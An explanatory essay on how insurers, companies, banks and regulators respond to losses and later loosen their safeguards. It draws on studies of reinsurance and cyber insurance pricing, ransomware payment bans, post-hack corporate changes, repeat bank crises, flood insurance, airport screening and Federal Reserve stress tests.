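Insurers may raise prices after a disaster because they think the danger is greater, or because their losses have left them less able to bear it. In *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, Froot and O'Connell (1999) found a way to distinguish these explanations using reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Natural catastrophes in the United States caused $38.6 billion in losses between 1992 and 1994, more than in the previous 43 years combined, and the price of reinsurance more than doubled.

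Their test depends on which contracts become more expensive. Reinsurers may learn something about freezes, or about the cost of rebuilding in New England, from a destructive winter freeze there, but very little about hurricanes in Florida. A price rise caused by a higher estimate of the danger should therefore fall mainly on contracts with exposure to New England or to freezes, while one caused by depleted capital should fall on every contract, because the same capital backs them all. New investors could replace the lost capital, but raising it is slow and expensive, so in the meantime reinsurers sell less cover and charge more for it.

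Froot and O'Connell applied this test to contracts that the largest broker had arranged between 1970 and 1994, measuring price as the premium per dollar of expected loss. A $10 billion catastrophe raised prices by an average of 19% to 40% over the following year and cut the amount of reinsurance that insurers bought by 5% to 16%. Beyond the 19% rise in the lowest estimate, an insurer with the whole market in the stricken region paid only about 4% more than one with no business there. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, prices rose most for the contracts least exposed to hurricanes. Froot and O'Connell concluded that depleted capital explained most of the increases. But reinsurers may have learned from Andrew that they had underestimated catastrophes of every kind, and Froot and O'Connell's method would count the resulting price increases as effects of a shortage of capital.

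The same reasoning suggests that insurers raised cyber prices after the rise in ransomware because they expected larger losses, not because they had run short of capital. American insurers' cyber premiums were $2.75 billion in 2020, or 0.38% of their $727 billion in property and casualty premiums. The rise in the loss ratio that year cost them roughly half a billion dollars, far too little to deplete the industry's capital. ProgramBusiness adds that cyber was less than 5% of most insurers' business and that they passed a good part of it on to reinsurers. Price rises also differed between clients, as they would if insurers had raised their loss estimates. Brokers told the GAO that they expected larger increases in 2021 for high-risk industries and for mid-size and larger organisations, while one expected only 5% to 10% for small organisations with strong controls.

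Some insurers refused whole sectors, including local government, education and airlines. One broker said that finding cover for new clients there had been close to impossible in the past year, even if their security was "best in class". An insurer allots only part of its capital to each kind of business, so cyber losses can use up that part while the company as a whole stays healthy. The higher estimate probably explains most of the rise in price, while scarce capital for cyber risk and the fear of many simultaneous claims better explain the halved limits and the refusals. This judgement rests on industry averages, and Froot and O'Connell's test would need data on individual cyber contracts.

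A client who treats the premium as a measure of danger may be misled if insurers are charging more because they are short of capital. The price will then fall when investors return, whether or not the threat has eased. Cyber premiums later fell, although criminals kept attacking.

A government can also supply the missing capital. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. An attack qualifies only if it endangers life, property or infrastructure and aims to coerce the public or the government, which excludes most crime committed for money. The GAO's *Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability* (2022) recommended that two federal agencies assess whether the government should also share losses from catastrophic cyberattacks. Some of the people Mott and colleagues interviewed doubted that it should,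 because they expected insurers and victims to spend more freely if the government guaranteed payment.

### Sanctions, pipelines and reporting

American authorities first targeted ransom payments. On 1 October 2020 the US Treasury warned that anyone who helped a victim pay a ransom, including an insurer, could be breaking the law if the criminals were under sanctions, even if the payer did not know who they were. It added that it would treat a prompt report to the police as a strong reason for leniency. The advisory created no new prohibition, but it made payment riskier. In February 2021 New York's insurance regulator told insurers to manage their cyber risk more carefully and to educate their clients about security, deliberately using insurance to reach other companies.

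Binding security rules for pipelines followed a disaster, as they had in aviation. After a ransomware attack began on 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The TSA, the airport security agency, was also responsible for pipelines, but its guidelines on their computer security had been voluntary. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered pipeline operators to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator available to officials at any time, and compare their defences with its guidelines within 30 days. A second order in July required specific defences. Operators complained that it was too rigid, and in 2022 the TSA rewrote it to specify results and let companies choose how to achieve them.

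Officials still did not know how many attacks there were. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up by Congress, had called for a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. Congress passed one two years later, in March 2022. It requires operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but these requirements take effect only once the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has issued a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and in 2025 postponed the final version to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

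### Fewer victims pay

Coveware negotiates with ransomware attackers and helps victims recover. About 85% of its clients paid a ransom in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. The share was 28% in early 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *Ransomware payments hit record low*). It fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, and only 15% of victims paid when the criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything. Coveware's clients may differ from other victims, and the mix of clients may have changed since 2019.

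Better backups are one likely reason, since a company that can restore its files has less need for a decryption key. Victims have also learned that a payment may buy nothing. A company can soon tell whether a key works, but it cannot check whether criminals have deleted stolen data. When police broke into LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) admits that many professional advisers had recommended paying LockBit because they assumed the gang would protect its reputation.

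Criminals can earn as much even when a smaller share of victims pays. The median payment in Coveware's figures for that quarter was $150,000, but the average was $1.88 million, because a few victims, law firms in particular, paid very large sums. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that about 29% of victims paid in 2025, while the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by half. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reported that criminals' total revenue hardly changed.

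### Banning payment

Paying a ransom can be the best choice for one victim and still make the next attack more likely. The FBI advises against paying for that reason, but concedes that executives who cannot run their business will consider every option. In 2021 North Carolina removed that choice for its public bodies by banning them from paying, and Florida did the same in 2022.

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransom payments by the public sector, including schools, hospitals and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. These measures are not yet law, and the government intends to include them in its National Security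 Bill. Officials had proposed a stricter plan more than two years earlier, which would have required every victim to report an attack and obtain a licence before paying (Martin, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, 2026). Under the current plan, officials would learn of a payment only after the victim had made it.

The ban's effect depends on whether criminals choose their victims. Many attack whoever has a weakness they can use. If one victim in ten is banned from paying, and would otherwise have paid as often and as much as the rest, the ban cuts the average takings from an attack by 10%. The share of Coveware's clients who paid fell by more than that between early 2024 and late 2025 without such a ban. If criminals choose their victims, they may attack companies instead of hospitals, which would still protect hospitals. But the government will not publish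 the list of infrastructure operators that the ban covers, and Martin got no answer when he asked how the ban would deter an attacker who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

A ban on ransom payments harms victims who cannot recover without the decryption key. Some of the councils it will cover are also in a sector that insurers had refused to insure. The government will spend £90 million on cyber security alongside the ban, but that money is for small and medium-sized businesses.

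### Which institutions moved first

| Step | Date | Time since early 2018 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI notice on targeted attacks | October 2019 | Under 2 years | Advice |
| US Treasury warning on sanctions | October 2020 | Nearly 3 years | Restated existing law |
| Insurers' first widespread price rises | Late 2020 | Nearly 3 years | Condition of buying cover |
| Insurers widely require specific controls | 2021 | 3 to 4 years | Condition of buying cover |
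| First pipeline directive | May 2021 | Over 3 years | Binding on pipeline operators |
| US reporting law | March 2022 | 4 years | Waits for a detailed rule |
| British ban on payments | Announced December 2026 | Nearly 9 years | Not yet law |

The FBI recognised the change first because victims complained to it, but it could only give advice. Insurers had the information and the means to act on it. They took two to three years to recognise the change, counting from the first targeted attacks, or about a year, counting from the thefts of late 2019. Once they accepted it, they raised prices within months, and annual renewals spread the new terms over the following year. They needed no legislation or public consultation, and each month of delay cost them money. But they did not act on the FBI's notice and raised prices only when their own claims had mounted.

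Governments had little data and no general power over private companies' security. The TSA already had authority and acted in three weeks, though only after the pipeline had stopped. Elsewhere, officials had to wait for a legislature to act and then for detailed rules. Still, a law reaches organisations that insurers cannot. In 2022 only 43% of British businesses had any cyber insurance, so the rest had no underwriter asking about their backups.

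## Whether organisations that suffer a loss take less risk afterwards

A large loss does not always give a company reason to tighten its defences, though many people would expect companies to do so after one, even without pressure from insurers or regulators. A shopkeeper who has budgeted for one burglary every ten years, for example, has no reason to buy a stronger lock just because one has happened.

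### The case for changing nothing

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, made this reasoning precise for companies that hackers attack. They gave the fullest account of their model in an earlier version of the paper, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018). A firm holds data worth stealing. Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack in a year and *C* the cost of one. Defences that hold the chance at *p* cost *A*/*p* a year, where *A* is a constant, so halving the chance doubles the bill and no budget can reduce the chance to zero. The firm chooses *p* to make its total cost as small as possible:

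*pC* + *A*/*p*, which is lowest at *p* = √(*A*/*C*).

The firm in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of losing 20 million. In this model, 1% is its best level if *A* is 2,000. It then spends 200,000 a year on defences, the same as its average yearly loss. If an attack succeeds, the firm loses 20 million, but *A* and *C* do not change, so the formula gives 1% for the following year too. The firm should pay for the damage and keep spending the same amount on defences.

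This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The firm and its customers must have known beforehand how likely an attack was and what it would cost, and they must act rationally. The firm must also have enough money left to make its planned investments, and the attack must not alter its future choices merely by having happened (an effect economists call hysteresis). A firm that runs short of cash may have to cut investment. Customers may leave if they discover that the firm was more exposed than they thought, and managers who discover the same thing should change its defences.

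| What the firm learns | Chance of loss if it changes nothing | Best yearly spending | Best chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1% | 200,000 | 1% |
| An attack costs 80 million, not 20 million | 1% | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| Attacks are four times as likely | 4% | 400,000 | 2% |

In the last row, the firm doubles its spending and still ends up with twice its original risk. Compared with doing nothing, returning to 1% would cost an extra 600,000 a year and save the same amount. These figures depend on the *A*/*p* formula, which Kamiya and colleagues chose for concreteness, but they show that a firm can respond well to a loss and still carry more risk than before.

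Real directors do not know the chance of an attack, so they can learn from each one, but a single attack is weak evidence about frequency. A director who sees a 2% possibility that the annual chance of a successful attack is 4% rather than 1% should raise her overall estimate only from 1.06% to 1.23% after a year with one. A larger change in policy than this implies may be reasonable, because the firm also learns how the attackers got in and what an attack costs.

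### What hacked companies changed

Kamiya and colleagues tested the benchmark on 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017, in which outsiders stole personal information from 224 listed American companies. State laws require companies to tell the people affected, which makes such attacks hard to hide. In the 165 cases with no other major company news around the same time, the victim's shares fell by an average of 0.84% over the three days around the announcement, relative to what the wider market would predict. For the average company in the sample, worth about $59 billion, that is $495 million. The average fall was 1.09% when the thieves took financial details such as card numbers. When they took only other personal data, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

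Investors seem to have reacted to more than the direct costs of the attacks. In a presentation of the results, Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that these costs accounted for only about 1% of the $104 billion of value lost in 75 attacks after which shares fell. This overstates the gap, because they had cost figures for just 21 of the attacks and in effect counted the others as zero. By choosing cases in which the price fell, they also included some falls that were ordinary noise. Among the 21 attacks with known costs, about 93% of the lost value was still unexplained. Shares in rival companies also fell, by 0.37% over three days, which suggests that investors had learned something about the threat to the whole industry.

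To see whether the companies themselves changed, Kamiya and colleagues paired 113 victims that had lost financial data with 113 similar companies in the same industries, and compared the three years before each attack with the three years after. The share of victims whose board explicitly oversaw company-wide risk rose by 19 percentage points more than it did among the matched companies. The chief executive's total pay did not change, but as a share of that pay, bonuses fell by 5 percentage points, stock options fell by 6.6 and restricted shares rose by 10.4. Options encourage risk-taking because they gain value when the share price rises and cannot fall below zero, whereas restricted shares encourage caution because they lose value when the price falls. Victims were no more likely than other companies to replace their chief executive.

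### A higher estimate or a smaller appetite

Kamiya and colleagues concluded in 2021 that an attack reduces a firm's risk appetite, but their model allows another reading. If volatile profits are costly to a firm, it has a best overall level of risk, and when one risk proves larger than it thought, it should cut others to get back to that level. A board that replaces options with restricted shares may be doing this. Its risk appetite would be unchanged, but it would have discovered that the firm was taking more risk than it wanted.

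The comparison with similar companies cannot settle the matter. Those companies could also read about the attack, so the 19-point difference measures only what the victims did beyond any general response in the industry. That extra response might be learning, if it came from private knowledge of their own weak defences, but it might equally have come from fright or a wish to satisfy angry customers and courts. The researchers also measured board oversight from companies' official filings, where a company has every reason to advertise its vigilance after a public embarrassment. Changes in pay are better evidence because they alter what the chief executive stands to gain.

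The attacked companies' debt rose by 2.4 percentage points of assets, against an average of about 22%, and their credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch. The increase in debt fits poorly with a general loss of risk appetite. The companies were borrowing to cover a shortfall, but a board that had become more cautious about everything could have issued shares instead. There is good evidence that attacked companies revised their estimates of the risk, but weaker evidence that they became less willing to take risk.

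These changes also do not show that the companies became safer. About 23% of the 224 companies suffered more than one attack in the period, while the average listed company had roughly a 0.5% chance of an attack in any year. But hackers prefer large, well-known companies, so repeated attacks do not prove that the victims learned nothing.

### The same banks, nine years apart

René Stulz, one of the economists who studied the cyberattacks, had earlier found much less change among banks. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) compared how American banks fared in the crisis of 1998 and the one that began in 2007. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors who had lost money sold other assets to raise cash. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital that month and needed a rescue, and shares in Citigroup and Chase Manhattan fell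 by about half within two months.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the *learning hypothesis*, a bank that suffers badly in a crisis changes its culture or business, or lowers its risk appetite, and so does better in the next one. Under the *business model hypothesis*, the bank's weakness is part of how it makes money. It does not change, because changing would be unprofitable or too difficult, and it suffers again. If every crisis were unique, a bank's losses in 1998 would not help predict its losses in 2007. Executives preferred the learning hypothesis. In early 2008, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers said that "we learned a ton" in 1998, when he had also held the post, but the bank went bankrupt that September.

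The study covered 347 banks that existed both in 1998 and at the end of 2006. It compared each bank's share-price fall in 1998, from the start of August to the year's low, with its share return from July 2007 to December 2008. For each percentage point a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost a further 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. A bank that lost 36% in 1998 instead of the average 26% would have lost about 38% a year instead of 31%. With size, debt and other differences held constant, the 1998 loss predicted the later return nearly as well as the bank's debt on the eve of the crisis did.

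Poor performance in 1998 also predicted failure. Of the 347 banks, 26 (7.5%) had failed by the end of 2009. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) lower was 5 percentage points more likely to fail. Returns over a similar period in 1997 had no predictive power, and the 1998 returns did not predict how banks performed in the calm of 2005 and 2006, so the study seems to have found a weakness specific to crises.

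The pattern is strong but far from universal. It came almost entirely from the worst-hit fifth of banks in 1998, and it did not appear among banks below the median size, which held less than about $2 billion of assets. Fahlenbrach and colleagues counted 51 banks in the bottom third in both crises, compared with about 39 if the two crises had been unrelated. Some 65 of the roughly 116 banks in the bottom third in 1998 were outside it nine years later.

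The 51 banks relied more on short-term borrowing, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic. In 2006 it made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other banks. Their share had been 27% in 1997, so they may have learned a little, but not enough. They also had about 30% more debt relative to their market value than other banks, and had grown much faster in the three years before each crisis.

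About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, and the link between the two crises was no stronger or weaker at these banks than at the rest, so a reckless chief executive cannot explain it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not find that short-term funding and fast growth fully explained it either, and they left open what else in a bank's business or culture might.

They also gave two reasons for caution. A bank might have learned from 1998 and bought safer assets that then did unexpectedly badly in 2007. And the shareholders of a bank that changed nothing may have been better off on average, because profits in good years could outweigh a rare disaster. This second possibility is the no-change benchmark again. A bank that already understood its exposure would have treated 1998 as an expected loss, and a study of its later losses could not distinguish it from a bank that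 had understood nothing.

### Hard times that left a mark

Bouwman and Malmendier (2015), in *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, found the opposite in regulatory data on American banks from 1984 to 2010. Banks that had survived a period with too little capital held more equity and took less risk 10 to 25 years later. They wrote off fewer loans, for example, and had steadier earnings.

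The two studies measured different kinds of loss. The losses of 1998 fell on shareholders and were short-lived for many of them, since the average bank's shares gained 18% in the six months after their lowest point. When a bank runs short of capital, supervisors can stop its dividends or close it, so its managers may lose their jobs. Shareholders also have less reason to demand caution than their losses suggest, because deposit insurance and government rescues pay for part of a disaster, while shareholders keep all the profits of the good years. Banks may learn more from a loss when the people who decide about risk bear it, though neither study tested this directly.

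Selection could produce the same contrast. Suppose 100 banks run short of capital, half of them cautious by habit and half bold. If 20% of the cautious banks and 60% of the bold ones fail, 40 cautious and 20 bold banks survive. The cautious share rises from half to two-thirds, although no bank has changed its behaviour. Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample has a related problem because it leaves out every bank that disappeared between 1998 and 2006. If the most reckless banks disappeared first, the study understates how persistent recklessness is.

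By contrast, Bouwman and Malmendier found that banks that had seen other banks fail moved towards less capital and more risk. Survivors may conclude that they were better run, when they were only luckier. The European Accounting Association's *Organizational Memory and Bank Accounting Conservatism* describes a study that found more caution, at least in bookkeeping. Banks that had been short of capital, or had seen others fail, recorded losses on their loans sooner. The researchers traced this mainly to the memory of managers and directors rather than to outside auditors.

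### Leaders who lived through it

If people, rather than institutions, remember losses, a bank's caution should depend on who runs it. Yu (2017), in *Is This Time Different?*, measured chief executives' exposure to the American savings and loan crisis by the rate of bank failures in the state where each was working at the time. About 2,900 banks and savings institutions failed or needed federal help in that crisis between 1986 and 1995. Her later results, in Singapore Management University's *Hard Lessons, Stronger Banks*, cover 426 chief executives of listed banks between 1995 and 2009. Those who had worked in the hardest-hit states ran safer banks, with fewer bad loans and more cash-like assets. In the worst months of the 2008 crisis, their banks' shares returned 4.2 percentage points more than those of their peers. The effect was strongest for people who had been senior executives during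 the earlier crisis and had to make the decisions themselves.

This seems to clash with Fahlenbrach and colleagues, who found that keeping the same chief executive made no difference. The reason may be that the shock of 1998 passed within months, while the savings and loan crisis lasted a decade and destroyed institutions. Yu's executives also avoided the specific risks that had caused the earlier crisis, property lending and interest rate risk. But her 2017 paper found no effect on how much debt their banks carried, and heavy debt was one of the weaknesses that the repeat losers of 1998 shared.

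Boards may pick a leader to suit a policy they already want. A cautious board would then hire a cautious veteran, and the veteran's past would explain nothing. Yu examined banks whose chief executive had retired because of age, and found that they became more cautious only after an experienced successor arrived. But the retirement determined only the timing of the change, and the board still chose the successor. Because executives don't choose where they are born, her better evidence is that the failure rate in their state of birth also predicted caution.

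Cole, Garcia-Feijoo and Hernandez (2024), in *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk*, studied the effects of more ordinary trouble on 658 bank chief executives from 1992 to 2022. Those who had earlier worked at a distressed bank, in a role below chief executive, ran banks with about 20% more liquid assets relative to size and capital ratios about 7% higher than other executives' banks. Good experiences had no effect, and recent bad ones mattered more than distant ones. After controlling for such experience, the study no longer found a significant effect of having worked through the savings and loan crisis. This weakens Yu's emphasis on rare catastrophes, although the two studies measure exposure to the crisis differently.

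Organisations can also become too cautious after a loss. Yu describes Japanese banks and companies that became so wary of debt after their own crisis in the late 1990s that they held back productive investment. Measured against the benchmark, they went from taking too much risk to taking too little.

### Failure in rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied organisations around the world that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They found that these organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failure faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience both affected how much it learned. According to Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen still advised managers to learn from smaller mistakes, because those cost less.

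These organisations learned to launch more reliably, but their appetite for risk need not have fallen. An engineering team that finds a faulty valve can replace it and launch as often as before, making each launch safer without giving up any income. Hacked companies are in much the same position, since leaving a login unprotected saves only the price of protecting it. A bank has more to lose by cutting its short-term borrowing, which makes it fragile but is usually cheap and lets it grow quickly. A bank that had given up such borrowing after 1998 would probably have earned less than its rivals in each of the good years that followed.

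## How tighter limits are loosened, kept or forgotten

Most strict limits impose a burden every year but bring a benefit only rarely, so someone will eventually propose loosening them. When nothing has gone wrong for years, it can be hard to tell whether the proposal is sensible or reckless.

### Three reasons for loosening

A limit may loosen because the threat has fallen, because better controls now provide the same protection, or through fading, when the people in charge no longer think about the event that led to it. Suppose the firm from the earlier examples faces a 40% chance each year of an attack that would cost 20 million. It has cut its chance of a loss to 1% with two measures. Monitoring software stops nine attacks in ten, and a rule that a colleague must approve every remote login stops three in four of the rest. Staff dislike the approval rule and ask the board to drop it.

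| What has changed | What the firm does | Chance of an attack | Chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps the rule | 40% | 1% |
| Attackers have lost interest | Drops the rule | 10% | 1% |
| New software stops 39 attacks in 40 | Drops the rule | 40% | 1% |
| Nothing | Drops the rule | 40% | 4% |
| Attackers have lost interest | Keeps the rule | 10% | 0.25% |

The last row is an example of the *ratchet*, where a limit stays in place after the reason for it has gone. The approval rule used to save the firm 600,000 a year in expected losses. Now that attacks are rarer, it saves 150,000 but takes as much staff time as before.

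Before loosening a limit, a board can ask for a measure of the threat that does not depend on the firm's own defences, such as the number of attacks on similar firms. It can also ask for a test of the remaining controls without the limit, such as hiring people to attack the firm with the approval rule switched off. If neither shows an improvement and the board has not openly decided to accept more risk, the limit is fading. To find a ratchet, the board can ask whether the same evidence would persuade it to adopt the limit today.

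Several years without a loss are a poor substitute for this evidence, since a firm with a 4% chance of a loss each year still has an 82% chance of going five years without one. A fall in attacks can also mislead if the limit is what deters the attackers. American hijackings almost stopped after 1973, but Landes estimated that passenger searches caused much of the drop, so the drop was not a reason to end the searches.

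### Floods, loans and drugs

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of fading memory, because threats and controls usually change at the same time. Flood insurance in the United States comes close to allowing it, because homeowners choose each year whether to buy and the federal government sets the price, which a flood does not affect. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked purchases through 643 major floods between 1990 and 2007.

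Gallagher found that in the year a flood hit a community, the number of flood insurance policies per person there rose 8% above the previous year's level. The increase peaked at 9% a year later, then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was no longer distinguishable from zero. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?*, a 2014 study of 153 counties in Georgia, also found that purchases rose after a flood and soon fell back.

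Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant, consistent with the official flood maps, and found no sign that a flood in one year changed the odds for the next. Better defences are an unlikely explanation for the decline, since governments had built most large flood works before 1980 and the same rise and fall followed later floods in the same places. Homeowners' responses also had little to do with the evidence. Given fifty years of flood records, one more flood should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, but insurance purchases rose as much after cheap floods as after costly ones, and a third as much in places that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area.

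Some of the decline may be due to turnover rather than forgetting, since newcomers to a town may never hear about its last flood. The increase in flood insurance disappeared faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, although counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from the rest. Letting a policy lapse was not always a mistake, as most homeowners paid 30 to 40% more for insurance than the official estimate of their expected losses.

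Berger and Udell (2003), in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, proposed that turnover also weakens banks. Loan officers learn to recognise bad loans by dealing with them. As years pass after a bank's last bout of bad loans, more of its officers have never dealt with any, and the veterans get out of practice. Managers also have few failures by which to judge the officers.

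Berger and Udell tested this on American banks between 1980 and 2000. They defined each bank's last bust as the year in the past ten when its reserves against bad loans were largest relative to its lending. Each year since the bust added 0.53 percentage points to the growth of the bank's business lending, or 2.65 points after five years, compared with average growth of 6.52%. The effect appeared at banks of every size and remained after the researchers controlled for changes in the national economy. After five years, the smallest banks were also charging about a quarter of a point less interest above the risk-free rate. The study did not track how many of the loans went bad, so looser standards are an inference from faster and sometimes cheaper lending.

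The Federal Reserve also asked senior managers at about 60 large banks each quarter whether they had changed their lending standards. They reported no easing as the last bust receded, even though lending at large banks grew faster. The managers may not have known what their loan officers were doing, may have been trying to offset it, or may have been hiding looser standards from their supervisors, as earlier researchers suspected. In any of these cases, a bank's lending could loosen while its written limits stayed the same, and a board that checked only its policy documents would miss the change.

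Companies can also loosen their limits because another goal competes for their attention. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed this idea from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Afterwards they applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more work connected to new clinical trials. This caution then declined, and the activities that replaced it led to new errors. Polidoro said that no company in the sample was equally good at safety and innovation.

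Lost income could explain part of this pattern, because a company that has just lost a product may cut research until its income recovers. Eight years is also a short time to observe a cycle that took seventeen years at NASA. Liu and Triantis simulated the cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* but added no new data. In their model, companies that put more weight on safety have fewer errors and therefore learn less from failure.

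### Airport screening

Airport security has loosened in some places for good reasons. In 2006, after police foiled a plot to bomb airliners with liquid explosives, the TSA banned all liquids from cabin bags. The ban was inconvenient and strained airlines' baggage systems, which put pressure on the agency to loosen it. After about six weeks, the agency replaced the ban with the present limit of 3.4 ounces (100 ml) per container. By then the FBI and other laboratories had found that the tiny amounts that fit in a small bag could not blow up an airliner, Fortune (2025) reported.

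PreCheck, which began in 2011, gives passengers who pay for a background check a lane with lighter screening. It is based on the premise that these passengers are less likely to attack, so it is only as good as the background check. Members could always keep their shoes on, but this stopped being an advantage in July 2025, when everyone else was allowed to as well. They still have shorter queues and can keep their belts on, according to Axios.

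Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended routine shoe removal at airport security on 8 July 2025, almost 20 years after it began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported her saying that a pilot programme had shown the TSA's equipment was good enough without it. Caleb Harmon-Marshall, a former TSA officer, agreed in Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). The department also promised more hospitality and shorter waits.

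Seven weeks after the change, the department's inspector general sent Noem an urgent letter about the results of covert tests, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Undercover investigators had tried to get simulated weapons and explosives through checkpoints. WTOP's *TSA's "shoes-on" policy faces pushback from prominent Senate Democrat* (2026) reported that the inspector general had found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively.

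In September the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The inspector general issued his final report on 1 November. The agency had 90 days to say whether it agreed but had not replied by March 2026. Noem had told lawmakers that her department had already carried out every recommendation, but the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. In April, after Noem had left office, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring back shoe removal.

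Noem's reason for the change, better controls, was legitimate, and she cited a trial as evidence. The later tests undermined that reason, and the department kept the result from the agency that could have acted on it. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much more often a hidden bomb would now get through.

The TSA has been more careful with liquids. Newer scanners build a three-dimensional image of a bag, and London's Heathrow used them to drop its 100 ml limit (Scientific American, *Heathrow dropped its 100-ml liquids rule. This scanner tech made it possible*). In September 2026 American officials said that some PreCheck passengers might soon be able to carry full water bottles, while the 3.4-ounce limit would stay for other liquids (CBS News, *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*, 2026). The change would apply only at airports with scanners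 that can tell water from other liquids. The TSA doesn't have the money to install these scanners everywhere, or even in every PreCheck lane (FOX 29, *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers*, 2026).

MarketBeat reported that only 255 of 432 American airports had the newer scanners in spring 2025, and that the rest may have to wait until 2043. If the TSA kept one national rule until then, the limit would still apply at some airports long after they had stopped needing it. But if the rules differed between airports, a passenger could set out with a full bottle and have to give it up on the way home.

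The ban on small knives is a clearer case of a ratchet. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier says the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who fight back. A small blade no longer gives a hijacker control of an aircraft. In March 2013 the TSA announced that it would allow short knives so that screeners could concentrate on explosives, but it abandoned the plan in June after flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected. The flight attendants' concern was reasonable, since a locked cockpit door doesn't protect the cabin crew. Schneier's argument is weaker against screening for explosives, because a bomb can destroy an aircraft without anyone entering the cockpit.

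Visitors without tickets can now go to the gates at 13 airports if they get approval online first, according to Katie Couric Media's *25 Years After 9/11, Airport Security Is Changing Once Again*. In *Have we forgotten the lessons of 9/11?*, Elliott (2026) questioned whether this was a good idea. The hijackers of 2001 all had tickets, so admitting only ticket holders would not have stopped them. As long as visitors pass through the same screening as passengers, the main drawback is probably longer queues.

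### Bank stress tests

American bank rules began to loosen about ten years after the crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which the strictest rules apply automatically from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve moved many banks between $100 billion and $250 billion to a stress test every other year, arguing that the failure of a smaller, simpler bank would do less harm. Lael Brainard, a Fed governor, voted against the changes because she thought they weakened core safeguards. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with just over $200 billion, it did more harm than regulators had expected from a bank of that size, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

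Banks have since done well in the tests. The severe scenario of 2025 cut their combined capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 the year before (American Banker, *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*). In 2026 the fall was the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Such results can mean banks have become safer or the test has become easier. The 2025 test was easier in at least one respect, because supervisors assumed commercial property prices would fall by 30%, compared with 40% in the 2024 test.

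The stress-test reforms that the Federal Reserve adopted in September 2026 invite public comment every year and, from 2028, base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two tests. The Federal Reserve expects this averaging to halve the yearly changes in requirements without materially altering their overall level, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

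Averaging should produce roughly that result. Each year the average moves by half the difference between the newest test result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary at random, that difference is typically as large as the one between consecutive years, so the buffer moves half as much as it would without averaging.

But averaging also slows the response to a real change. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in each annual test until the bank moves into riskier loans, and by 5.2 points in each test afterward. Under the old rule, its buffer would rise by 2.2 points after the first test that reflects the change. Under the new rule, it would rise by 1.1 points then and another 1.1 a year later. If the bank had 100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its requirement during that year would be 1.1 billion lower than its latest test implied. Averaging delays reductions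 just as much, so it does not loosen the limit over the long run.

Comments on the scenarios may do more to loosen it. Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish each scenario by 15 October, take comments for at least 30 days and settle the final version by 15 February (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Banks will have good reason to argue that a scenario is too harsh, and few others will take the trouble to argue the opposite.

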